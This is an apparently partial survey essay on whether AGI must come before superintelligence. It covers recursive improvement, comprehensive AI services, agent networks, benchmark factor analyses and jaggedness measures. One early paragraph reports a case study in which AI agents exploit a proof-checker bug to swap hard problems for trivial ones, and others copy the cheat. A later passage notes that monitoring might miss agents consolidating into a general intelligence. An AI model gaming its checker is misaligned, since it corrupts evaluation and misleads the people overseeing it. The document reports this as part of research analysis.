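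The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The gains can come from better designs and code, better data and tools, or a division of labour that frees resources for further growth. Its speed depends on whether research gets harder. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research and the first takes 12 months. If all the improvements are equally hard, the second takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and an endless series is over within 24 months. If each improvement is instead twice as hard as the one before, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, and every improvement takes 12 months.

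There is evidence that research does get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they think artificial researchers could more than make up for this. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, then after about 15 months a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money. These extra researchers would speed up only the thinking, since running experiments and building chip factories also take time.

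Recursive improvement is also slowed by the difficulty of evaluation, because a system can improve itself only if it has a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements. In a case study described by Genewein and colleagues, agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents protested and eventually organised a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. A self-improving system that relied on such a checker might get better at cheating.

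All four routes start from AGI because Genewein and colleagues were asking what comes after it. But none of the routes requires a human-level starting point, and developers already pursue all four with today's models. Genewein and colleagues also remark that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, which changes what the middle stage would look like. Today's models are far ahead of people at some things and behind at others, so a model will become an AGI when it catches up on enough of its weak points. A model that is already better at mathematics than any mathematician might become an AGI only when it learns to manage a month-long project. It would still be true that AGI came before superintelligence, but "human-level" would describe only the last few abilities the model acquired.

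### Never matching the human profile

Schneider goes further and denies that AGI must come before superintelligence. She defines "strict AGI" as a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. She calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. GPT-4, for example, scored well above the average person on a range of standardised exams, but like other chatbots it made up facts and tended to agree with what its users already believed.

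If developers gradually removed the deficits, the result would still not be strict AGI, because it could write a ten-page paper in seconds. To make it match a person, developers would have to hold back its best abilities, and it is hard to see why they would do that just to satisfy a definition. So AI might go straight from savant to superintelligence. Schneider does not claim that AI will reach superintelligence, because machines might always be worse than people at some things, such as reasoning about emotions or morality.

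This is a good argument against strict AGI as a stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who agree with her conclusion, also show that it would hardly trouble someone who believes in a single scale. Every climber who reaches a summit has passed the three-quarter mark, but they don't all take the same path. Likewise, a machine could pass through an overall human level with some abilities well above ours and others well below. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject this reply only because they reject the idea of a single scale.

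Schneider's argument also depends on her demanding definition of AGI. Genewein and colleagues require an AGI to reach the median human level on most tasks, and allow it to exceed that level. A savant system that steadily overcame its deficits would meet their standard before it became a superintelligence. Her argument therefore refutes the claim that AGI must come first only if AGI means a copy of the human profile of abilities, rather than a minimum level of ability.

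Schneider's argument has little to do with generality. She thinks chatbots are already general intelligences, because they combine information from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations, and that they may be ancestors or components of whatever surpasses us. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* likewise finds it hard to see how today's AI is not already general, since the distinction only arose when people began using the term "AI" for programs that did single tasks, such as reading handwriting. If breadth is enough for AGI, the middle stage has already begun. But Schneider's argument implies that people who expect a human-like machine to appear before superintelligence may wait for a warning sign that never comes.

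### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler objects to the assumption that general intelligence must reside in a single machine. His alternative, "comprehensive AI services", consists of systems that each do a limited task with limited resources and time. One of his examples is an ideal translation system, which would have extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but use it only to translate text.

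He expects such services to become superhuman because, he argues, advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and this will accelerate the research. On this account, the improvement takes place across a whole research enterprise, so no machine has to rewrite itself. One program might propose network designs while another tests them.

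The services are comprehensive because together they can make new services. Suppose a port wants software to plan how its cranes unload ships, and nobody sells any. One service would interpret the request and ask for clarification, and others would design, test and monitor the new system. The port would end up with a crane planner that could do nothing else. If this works for any request, the services together can do any task, although no single service can.

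Drexler concludes that services at a superintelligent level would come before any AGI agent, and that such an agent would then add little value. This directly challenges the claim that superintelligence depends on AGI, because developers would get superhuman abilities in all areas without first building a general agent. It also reverses the usual order if "AGI" means a single agent.

But the model moves generality from a single system to the collection of services. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, Drexler said that the C in CAIS, his abbreviation for comprehensive AI services, "does the work of the G in AGI". If the collection counts as one system, it becomes an AGI when it can do most tasks about as well as the median person. It would presumably reach that point before it far exceeded people at nearly everything, so AGI would still precede superintelligence.

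Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is broadly sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, but he questions how far the division of labour can go. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he wrote, and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how separate services would share that work. He also argues that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need similar faculties, merging them may be more efficient.

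Ngo's most telling point is that an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and great skill at planning to choose and coordinate the services for an unfamiliar task. Such an overseer sounds a lot like the AGI it was supposed to replace. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too. In that case, they disagree about whether such a divided system could compete with a unified one.

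In his summary of the report, Rohin Shah (2019) also expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and to need less computing power. But he expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build one. In computer vision and language processing, networks that learned a whole task had outperformed systems that engineers assembled from separate parts, and he thought robotics was going the same way.

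Both critics accept that very capable collections of services may precede a general agent, so neither fully defends the usual order. They disagree with Drexler mainly about whether the agent would then overtake those services.

Developments since 2019 have partly contradicted Drexler. He expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can now translate, summarise and write code. Developers start with a broad model and adapt it to particular jobs. Drexler has since accepted that this weakens his argument that a single general system would be harder to build. He was closer to the truth about recursive improvement, which so far consists mostly of people using AI tools in their research rather than a machine rewriting itself.

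### A network of lesser agents

Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply a similar idea to AGI itself. They suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs. The agents might form something like a company, or they might trade with one another as people do in financial markets, where prices combine information that no single trader has. Narrower specialists may also be cheaper for some jobs, so businesses would have a reason to use them even if more general agents were available.

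An AGI formed from a group of AI agents could be hard to notice. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, includes monitoring individual agents and unusual dealings between pairs of them. The proposal acknowledges that this could miss a larger group consolidating into a general intelligence.

If the network kept growing, it could become superintelligent even though no agent in it had ever been an AGI. As with Drexler's services, whether AGI comes first depends on what one counts, since the network passes through the AGI stage but no individual agent does. The dependence claim is harder to defend, at least as a claim about what developers must build, because nobody would ever have had to build a general agent.

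But if collectives count as superintelligence, human ones may count too, since they achieve things that no individual can. The economist E. Glen Weyl, in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In that sense, it came before any AI. Genewein and colleagues avoid this result by requiring superintelligence to be artificial and to outperform large groups of human experts. A network of agents that only worked together as well as people do would therefore fall well short.

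### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, defines its milestones by AI's role in AI research. AI first takes over the coding, then the rest of the research, and the automated researchers then produce superintelligence. Later revisions have changed the dates but kept this sequence. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) compare the process to Good's intelligence explosion, but object that no existing architecture had shown it could improve itself autonomously.

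This chain is a more serious objection to the dependence claim than Schneider's argument. Superintelligence still depends on an earlier stage, but that stage is automated AI research rather than AGI. A system that was better than every human AI researcher but poor at law and diplomacy would fall short of AGI on most definitions, yet it might still be able to design a superintelligence.

The chain mostly postpones the need for generality. Even the automated researcher must be fairly general, because it has to understand other people's work, form hypotheses and decide what to try next. The system it eventually builds has to be good at law, diplomacy and everything else. If the researcher adds those abilities one at a time, there will be an AGI along the way, perhaps only briefly. If a single new design brings them all at a superhuman level, there may be no separate AGI stage, in which case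 AGI does not have to precede superintelligence.

AI already does some of this work. According to Genewein and colleagues, it helps write research code and plan and analyse experiments. AI systems have converted Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks, and improved circuits in production chips. In mathematics, OpenAI used AI to generate hundreds of manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. Ideas in AI research are often harder to check, because someone has to train a model to find out whether they work.

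These examples show what AI can do, but not how much of AI research it does. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun, and cite a 2026 proposal by Chan and others for measuring its extent and effects. The extent of automation can differ widely from its effect on the speed of research. Suppose a research project spends 40% of its time on writing code, 30% on running experiments, and 30% on deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI did all the coding instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. If AI also did the deciding and interpreting instantly, the project would go about 3.3 times as fast. Any further gain would require faster or fewer experiments.

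## Statistical studies of test scores

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human abilities fit on one scale, and researchers now apply their statistical methods to language models. The results provide evidence about the single-scale claim that formal theory cannot. If models rank in much the same order on every test, the choice of weights for combining different abilities will hardly matter, even if nobody can justify one set of weights.

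### What a general factor is

These studies start with a table of scores in which each row is a model and each column is a test, usually called a benchmark in AI research. Every pair of tests has a correlation, which is 1 if scores on the two rise exactly in step, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first component. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If twelve tests were unrelated, each component would account for a twelfth of the variation, or about 8%. If scores on all twelve rose and fell exactly together, the first component would account for all of it.

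When every pair of K tests has about the same correlation r, there is a simple formula for the first component's share of the variation, which statisticians call variance:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

When twelve tests correlate with one another at 0.79, the first component accounts for 81% of the variance. A large share therefore mostly reflects high correlations between the tests. Using fewer tests also raises the share. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 54% for twelve tests and 75% for two.

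Factor analysis is a closely related method that sets aside the variation peculiar to each test and models only the variation the tests share. If one factor accounts for most of this shared variation and every test depends on it, researchers call it a general factor. To decide how many factors to keep, they often use parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same size as the real one, see how large the factors become by chance, and keep only the factors from the real data that are larger.

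In 1904, Charles Spearman found a general factor in people's test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores and predicts job performance, education and health. Psychologists still disagree about what the general factor is. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy, but a general factor can also appear when no general ability exists.

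A general factor summarizes correlations, and several different causes can produce the same correlations, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. If there are nine independent skills and each test draws equally on six of them, two tests will share four skills on average, which gives a correlation of about 0.67. An analyst who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, even if no single skill entered into every test.

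### How much one dimension explains

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts AI models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Their difficulty was that most models take only a few of the available tests, and that a test soon becomes too easy to separate the best models. They had 179 models and 38 tests but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. To join the tests together, they assumed that each score follows one equation:

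score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability, a single number.
- D is the test's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when C and D are equal.

A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. The value of C was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, the equation predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. On a far harder test, both would score close to zero, so that test alone could not distinguish them.

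The equation assumes a single dimension, so it would produce an index even if that assumption were badly wrong. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do. The equation's fit is better evidence for the assumption. On tests with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The index also shared 85% of its variation with a quite different measure, the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

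Correlations between tests are also high. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, sorted more than a dozen benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Models' ranks on a coding test therefore predict their ranks in mathematics almost as well as they predict their ranks on another coding test.

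Other researchers have looked for a general factor without assuming one. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. Among the 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) with complete scores, the first component explained 79.4% of the variance and was the only one retained by parallel analysis.

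These two results are not fully independent, because both use scores from the leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. Studies of other data give different figures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 19 tasks on another leaderboard and found a factor that explained 72% of the shared variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of tests, including operating a computer and understanding video, and found a first component that explained only about half the variance.

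| Study | Data | First dimension's share |
|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 tests | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Kearns | 19 tasks on one leaderboard | 72% of shared variance |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |

The share depends on which tests and models the analyst includes, so none of these figures is the true one. But they all show that the tests have a great deal in common, which rules out the idea that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) points out that many leaderboards implicitly treat benchmarks this way.

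Even creativity seems to follow the pattern. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a single creativity factor that explains 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six creative domains. The figure was still 76.8% after the researchers removed the part of the scores that they could predict from fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They conclude that creativity is more than fluid reasoning. That may be so, but they did not control for other factors, such as how recent and how large the models are.

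### Later models are better at everything

The people in Spearman's studies were not successive versions of a product. AI models are, and this alone can create a general factor.

Suppose that companies release a batch of models in each of three years, and that average scores on both a coding test and a medical test rise from 40 to 60 to 80. Within each batch, scores on either test have a standard deviation of 5 points (roughly their usual distance from the average), and the correlation between coding and medical scores is 0. When all three batches are combined, the correlation is 0.91.

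The real data have this problem. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024, so the first will tend to show higher correlations just because it spans more time. Rapid improvement makes this worse. The first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that its index for the best models has risen by 14 points a year since then. The rate for models without this kind of reasoning is 6 points a year.

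One remedy is to subtract the score expected for a model's release date from its actual score, then analyse the differences. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but every pair of tests was still positively correlated.

Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 percentage points. The drop was 14.9, so Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. The narrow miss matters less than the margin of error, which ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. With so few complete sets of scores, Zhu could not tell whether release date explains hardly any of the factor's dominance or a large part of it.

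In both studies, a general factor remains after the correction. Zhu notes that the correction may go too far, because newer models also have better data and training, and subtracting the effect of date removes some real progress.

Model size may also explain what remains. Companies offer small, cheap models alongside large, expensive ones, and the large ones usually do better across tasks. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which dropped to 0.48 after he removed what he could predict from the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. He argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. In his statistical model, which takes size into account, the two largest factors explain 41% and 36% of the shared variance, so neither dominates.

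But his results don't support that explanation as well as they seem to. His new model included size, but it also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. A version with the curve but without size split the variance in nearly the same way, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. But when Zhu tried a similar transformation on newer models, the leading factor's share rose to 91.8%.

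The single-scale claim depends little on whether the cause is date, size or something else, because a scale can be useful whatever moves systems along it. The cause matters more for interpreting the scale. If the general factor mostly reflects how much recent technology and computing power went into a model, it is closer to a measure of investment than of intelligence. A high score would then not show that a model will do well at tasks quite unlike the tests.

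### Evidence for more dimensions

After Epoch AI removed the first component from its data, a second one of borderline statistical significance remained. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents, which means carrying out multi-step tasks such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test.

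Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for a contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become outstanding at advanced mathematics as a by-product. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, though it adds that such training might also transfer widely.

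In a deep world, developers could get from narrow AI to AGI by raising one ability. In a contingent world, they would have to develop each skill separately, and broad progress would last only as long as they kept investing in it.

Zhu tested for a second dimension in two ways, and the results conflict. He had predicted that the four economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the correction for release date, but this hypothesis failed too. He then hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven tests. The simple average of those tests accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. This advantage held for linear methods, which fitted the data best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. With the linear methods, three factors also predicted most of the non-economic tests better than the average did. So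 a single index seems to leave out a little information, which is not specific to economic work.

The number of dimensions also depends on the researcher's choices. According to Zhu, Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues used a more permissive rule for keeping factors and found eight across 60 models. Kearns's parallel analysis suggested five.

### Has the general factor weakened?

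Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided models into four periods and calculated the first component for each period from four tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
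| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last decline coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that companies had all relied on bigger networks and more data, and then began to specialise.

The final figure cannot support this conclusion because it comes from only four models. The first component reached 64% in about one in twenty of Krakauer's random tables for seven models, and chance would produce such a figure more often with four. So 64% is compatible with a strong general factor or with none. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for the group of four. In the groups he could test, no second factor was larger than chance would produce. When he pooled all the models, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

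He relies more on a comparison of the two middle periods. On a set of five tests, the share fell from 92% to 77%, and each period was too short for release dates to explain much. But each figure is based on seven models, and the fall could have causes other than specialisation. As models approach full marks on an old test, the differences between their scores become small and partly random, which weakens that test's correlation with the others even if no company has specialised.

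Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities after accounting for the general factor. When he removed the first component from five tests, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign that improvement in one ability comes at the expense of another.

Most of this result follows from arithmetic. All five tests had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it was almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests of similar spread, this makes the average correlation about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The negative average is therefore not evidence that gaining one ability makes models worse at another. The way the tests paired up may still be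 meaningful, with school arithmetic grouped with programming, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science.

### People and models on one scale

All these studies rank models against other models, but AGI and superintelligence are defined by comparison with people. It might not be possible to place humans on a scale that works well for models.

This kind of analysis also doesn't reveal weaknesses that all models share. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on visual puzzles than on mathematics, the two tests would correlate perfectly and the general factor would explain all the variation between models, even though every model was much worse at the puzzles. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test drops out of the analysis. Models can therefore show a dominant general factor and still have a profile of abilities quite unlike a person's.

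In September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index to include nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. On the Diamond version of GPQA, one of these science tests, skilled people without training in the subject got 22%, less than expected from guessing. Experts in the subject got 81%, and the best model got 95%.

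According to the equation behind the original index, if a person and a model have different values of C, the one with the higher value should do better on every test, whatever its difficulty. The equation therefore cannot reproduce results in which a person beats a model at puzzles but loses to it at science, because no single value of C for the person fits both.

The researchers therefore used four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic ability, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. By their estimate, the best models had passed every human level in science, had just reached the level of skilled generalists in agentic work, and were somewhere between average people and experts in fluid intelligence. The four-axis version was much better than a single axis at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

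The details of this analysis are shaky. Only 6% of the table's cells contained scores, and the calculation settled on one set of axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, mainly for agentic work. Another team might well find three axes or six. The need for more than one axis is much more secure, because it follows directly from the fact that people score higher than models on some tests and lower on others.

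Haznitrama and colleagues found similar differences in a smaller study. They gave ten models and a handful of people three tests that clinicians use on patients. In one, participants find the missing piece of a pattern. People scored 81% when the puzzles used pictures but about 44% when they used strings of text, whereas models did better with text. In another, participants search boxes for hidden tokens. People mainly struggled to remember where they had looked. Models had a full record of their moves but still made poor choices when the boxes were shown as images.

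The models' scores on the pattern puzzles with pictures were almost unrelated to their average scores on standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few models. If it holds up, the general factor is strong partly because standard benchmarks leave such tests out.

### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a number for how far a model's profile departs from the human one. The method of this Google DeepMind group has two steps:

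1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below people. To stop one extreme result from swamping the rest, cut off anything beyond a limit such as 3 or −3.
2. Take the standard deviation of these z-scores across all tasks. This is the jaggedness index, J.

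A model would have a J of 0 if it were equally far above people at everything, or equally far below. Morris and colleagues give an example using a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). People average 6.24 points on the contest, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8%.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average z | J |
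|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 points, z = 1.99 | 41%, z = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 points, z = 2.29 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. That gap is 3.01 for the older model and 1.82 for the newer one. The newer model scores higher on both tasks, but its gain is larger on the weaker one, so its profile is smoother than the older model's.

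Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration, and two tests are too few to show that AI is becoming less jagged. A different pair could easily give the opposite result. AIME has a maximum of 15 points, so even perfect scores on both tests would give z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47. A model that made no mistakes would still count as jagged, because the human scores leave more room at the top of one test than the other. The two tests also have different comparison groups. The people who take AIME are strong young mathematicians. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would have had higher z-scores in mathematics and therefore higher J values.

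The index does help to separate a system's minimum level of ability from the unevenness of its abilities, which the term "human-level" conflates. Morris and colleagues treat AGI as a minimum level with spikes of much greater ability above it, so a system could reach that level and still be very jagged. It could also transform particular industries before reaching that level, if its spikes were in the abilities those industries rely on. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weak points.

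### Scoring models against human abilities

Some researchers start from a list of what people can do and check how much of it a model covers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a higher bar than the median human used by Genewein and colleagues. The paper scores models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. These abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from factor analyses of human test scores.

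| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

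These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the scores don't show how newer models perform.

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. Between the two models, the mathematics score rose from 4% to 10%, while the score for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, stayed at zero. A later model could reach 90% by getting full marks for everything else, yet forget each day's work by the next morning. Employers would probably not consider it 90% as useful as a human colleague.

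The score for each ability is also capped. A system that solved problems beyond any living mathematician would get the same 10% for mathematics as one that had mastered only the school and college material. The cap makes sense if the aim is to detect AGI, since brilliance at one thing should not make up for a gap elsewhere. But the scale stops at 100%, so it cannot measure superintelligence.

DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also lists ten abilities, but its list is different. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. General knowledge and mathematics, which together make up a fifth of the total for Hendrycks and colleagues,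 are not listed separately.

The DeepMind group proposes giving a system private tests that it cannot have seen in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions, and the group would report what percentage of them the system beats at each ability. These percentages would form a profile and would not be combined into a single total. The group has not yet applied the procedure to a real system, and its published profiles are hypothetical. It says that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

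Fewer people would be above the human median on all ten abilities than on any one of them. If the abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would be. A system that was just above the median on every ability would therefore be more evenly capable than most of the people in the comparison, even though it was not outstanding at anything.

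Both frameworks take their categories from research on people, and machine abilities may not divide into the same categories. The DeepMind group accepts that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities for which psychology has no category.

### Do separately built models become alike?

Test scores measure only what models do. Two models might get the same scores by different means, so scores alone are poor evidence that developers are converging on a common design, which is one form of the shared-endpoint claim.

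In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the internal representations of image and language models. A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. The researchers took pictures with matching captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how often the two sets of neighbours matched. They matched more often for more capable language models, even though these had learned from text and the image models from pictures. The researchers suggested that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world behind both kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality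 behind appearances.

The highest agreement score was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours, and the researchers left open whether that was a strong match with some noise or a weak match. Krakauer points out that today's language models nearly all use one type of network, the transformer, and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. These similarities could explain part of the agreement, whether or not there is a single best way to represent the world.

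Even full convergence of this kind would leave developers with many choices about the final product. Image models in a car and a hospital might represent a bicycle in the same way, but a developer would still have to choose whether to build a system that drives, one that reads medical scans, or one that does both.

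## Specialised and general systems compared

If narrow AI is the stage before AGI, general systems should develop out of specialised ones. Enough systems of both kinds now exist to check this. Developers have sometimes broadened a narrow system step by step, but they built most of today's general models differently, and in several fields these models now outperform specialised ones.

### From one game to many

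DeepMind's series of game-playing programs is the best example of AI systems gradually becoming more general. Each program needed less human help than the last, and the later ones could learn more games.

| Program | What people supplied | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules and 30 million positions from human games | Go | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules | Go | Beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo 100–0 |
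| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | Go, chess, shogi | Won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish |
| MuZero (2019) | Legal moves and rewards, but no rules for what a move does | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games | At least matched AlphaZero at the board games |

In this series, the learning method became more general without any loss of skill. But MuZero still produced narrow systems. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and the network that had mastered chess could not play Go.

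In 2022, another DeepMind group built a single network, Gato, that could caption photographs, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. The researchers turned words, images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence, then trained the network to predict what came next. For most of the control tasks, they used recordings of specialised agents that had already learned to do them. Gato therefore depended on narrow AI, but it performed much worse than many of those agents. It reached at least half the expert score on about 450 of 604 tasks.

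Chatbots came from language models rather than from merging specialised systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, points out that a language model, like a chess engine, trains on a single task, in its case predicting the next word. But to predict words well, a model has to pick up grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task because a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, by contrast, brain damage can take away language and leave chess and mathematical ability intact.

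If he is right, developers could get a general system from a narrow training task without first building a narrow product. They still benefited from narrow research. Google researchers working on machine translation in 2017 developed the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models.

### Head-to-head comparisons

In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on text that was about half financial. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, a general model, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a test of multi-step arithmetic on company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. Much smaller programs built for a single job, such as picking out names in financial agreements, still beat GPT-4 at that job.

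Medicine followed a similar pattern. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without medical tuning. They gave the model solved examples similar to each new question, had it write out its reasoning, and repeated the question with the answer options in a different order, then took the most common answer.

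Neither comparison isolates the effect of generality. OpenAI had used far more computing power to train GPT-4 than Bloomberg could for its model, and a specialised model trained with as much computing power might have outperformed GPT-4. The comparisons do show that a specialised system can lose its advantage to a general model that improves faster.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 OpenAI study, is more informative because the two systems it compares came from the same company and model family. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave its general model o1 extra training in programming. Engineers also wrote a procedure for the contest, in which the resulting system, o1-ioi, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose up to 50 to submit.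 It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field.

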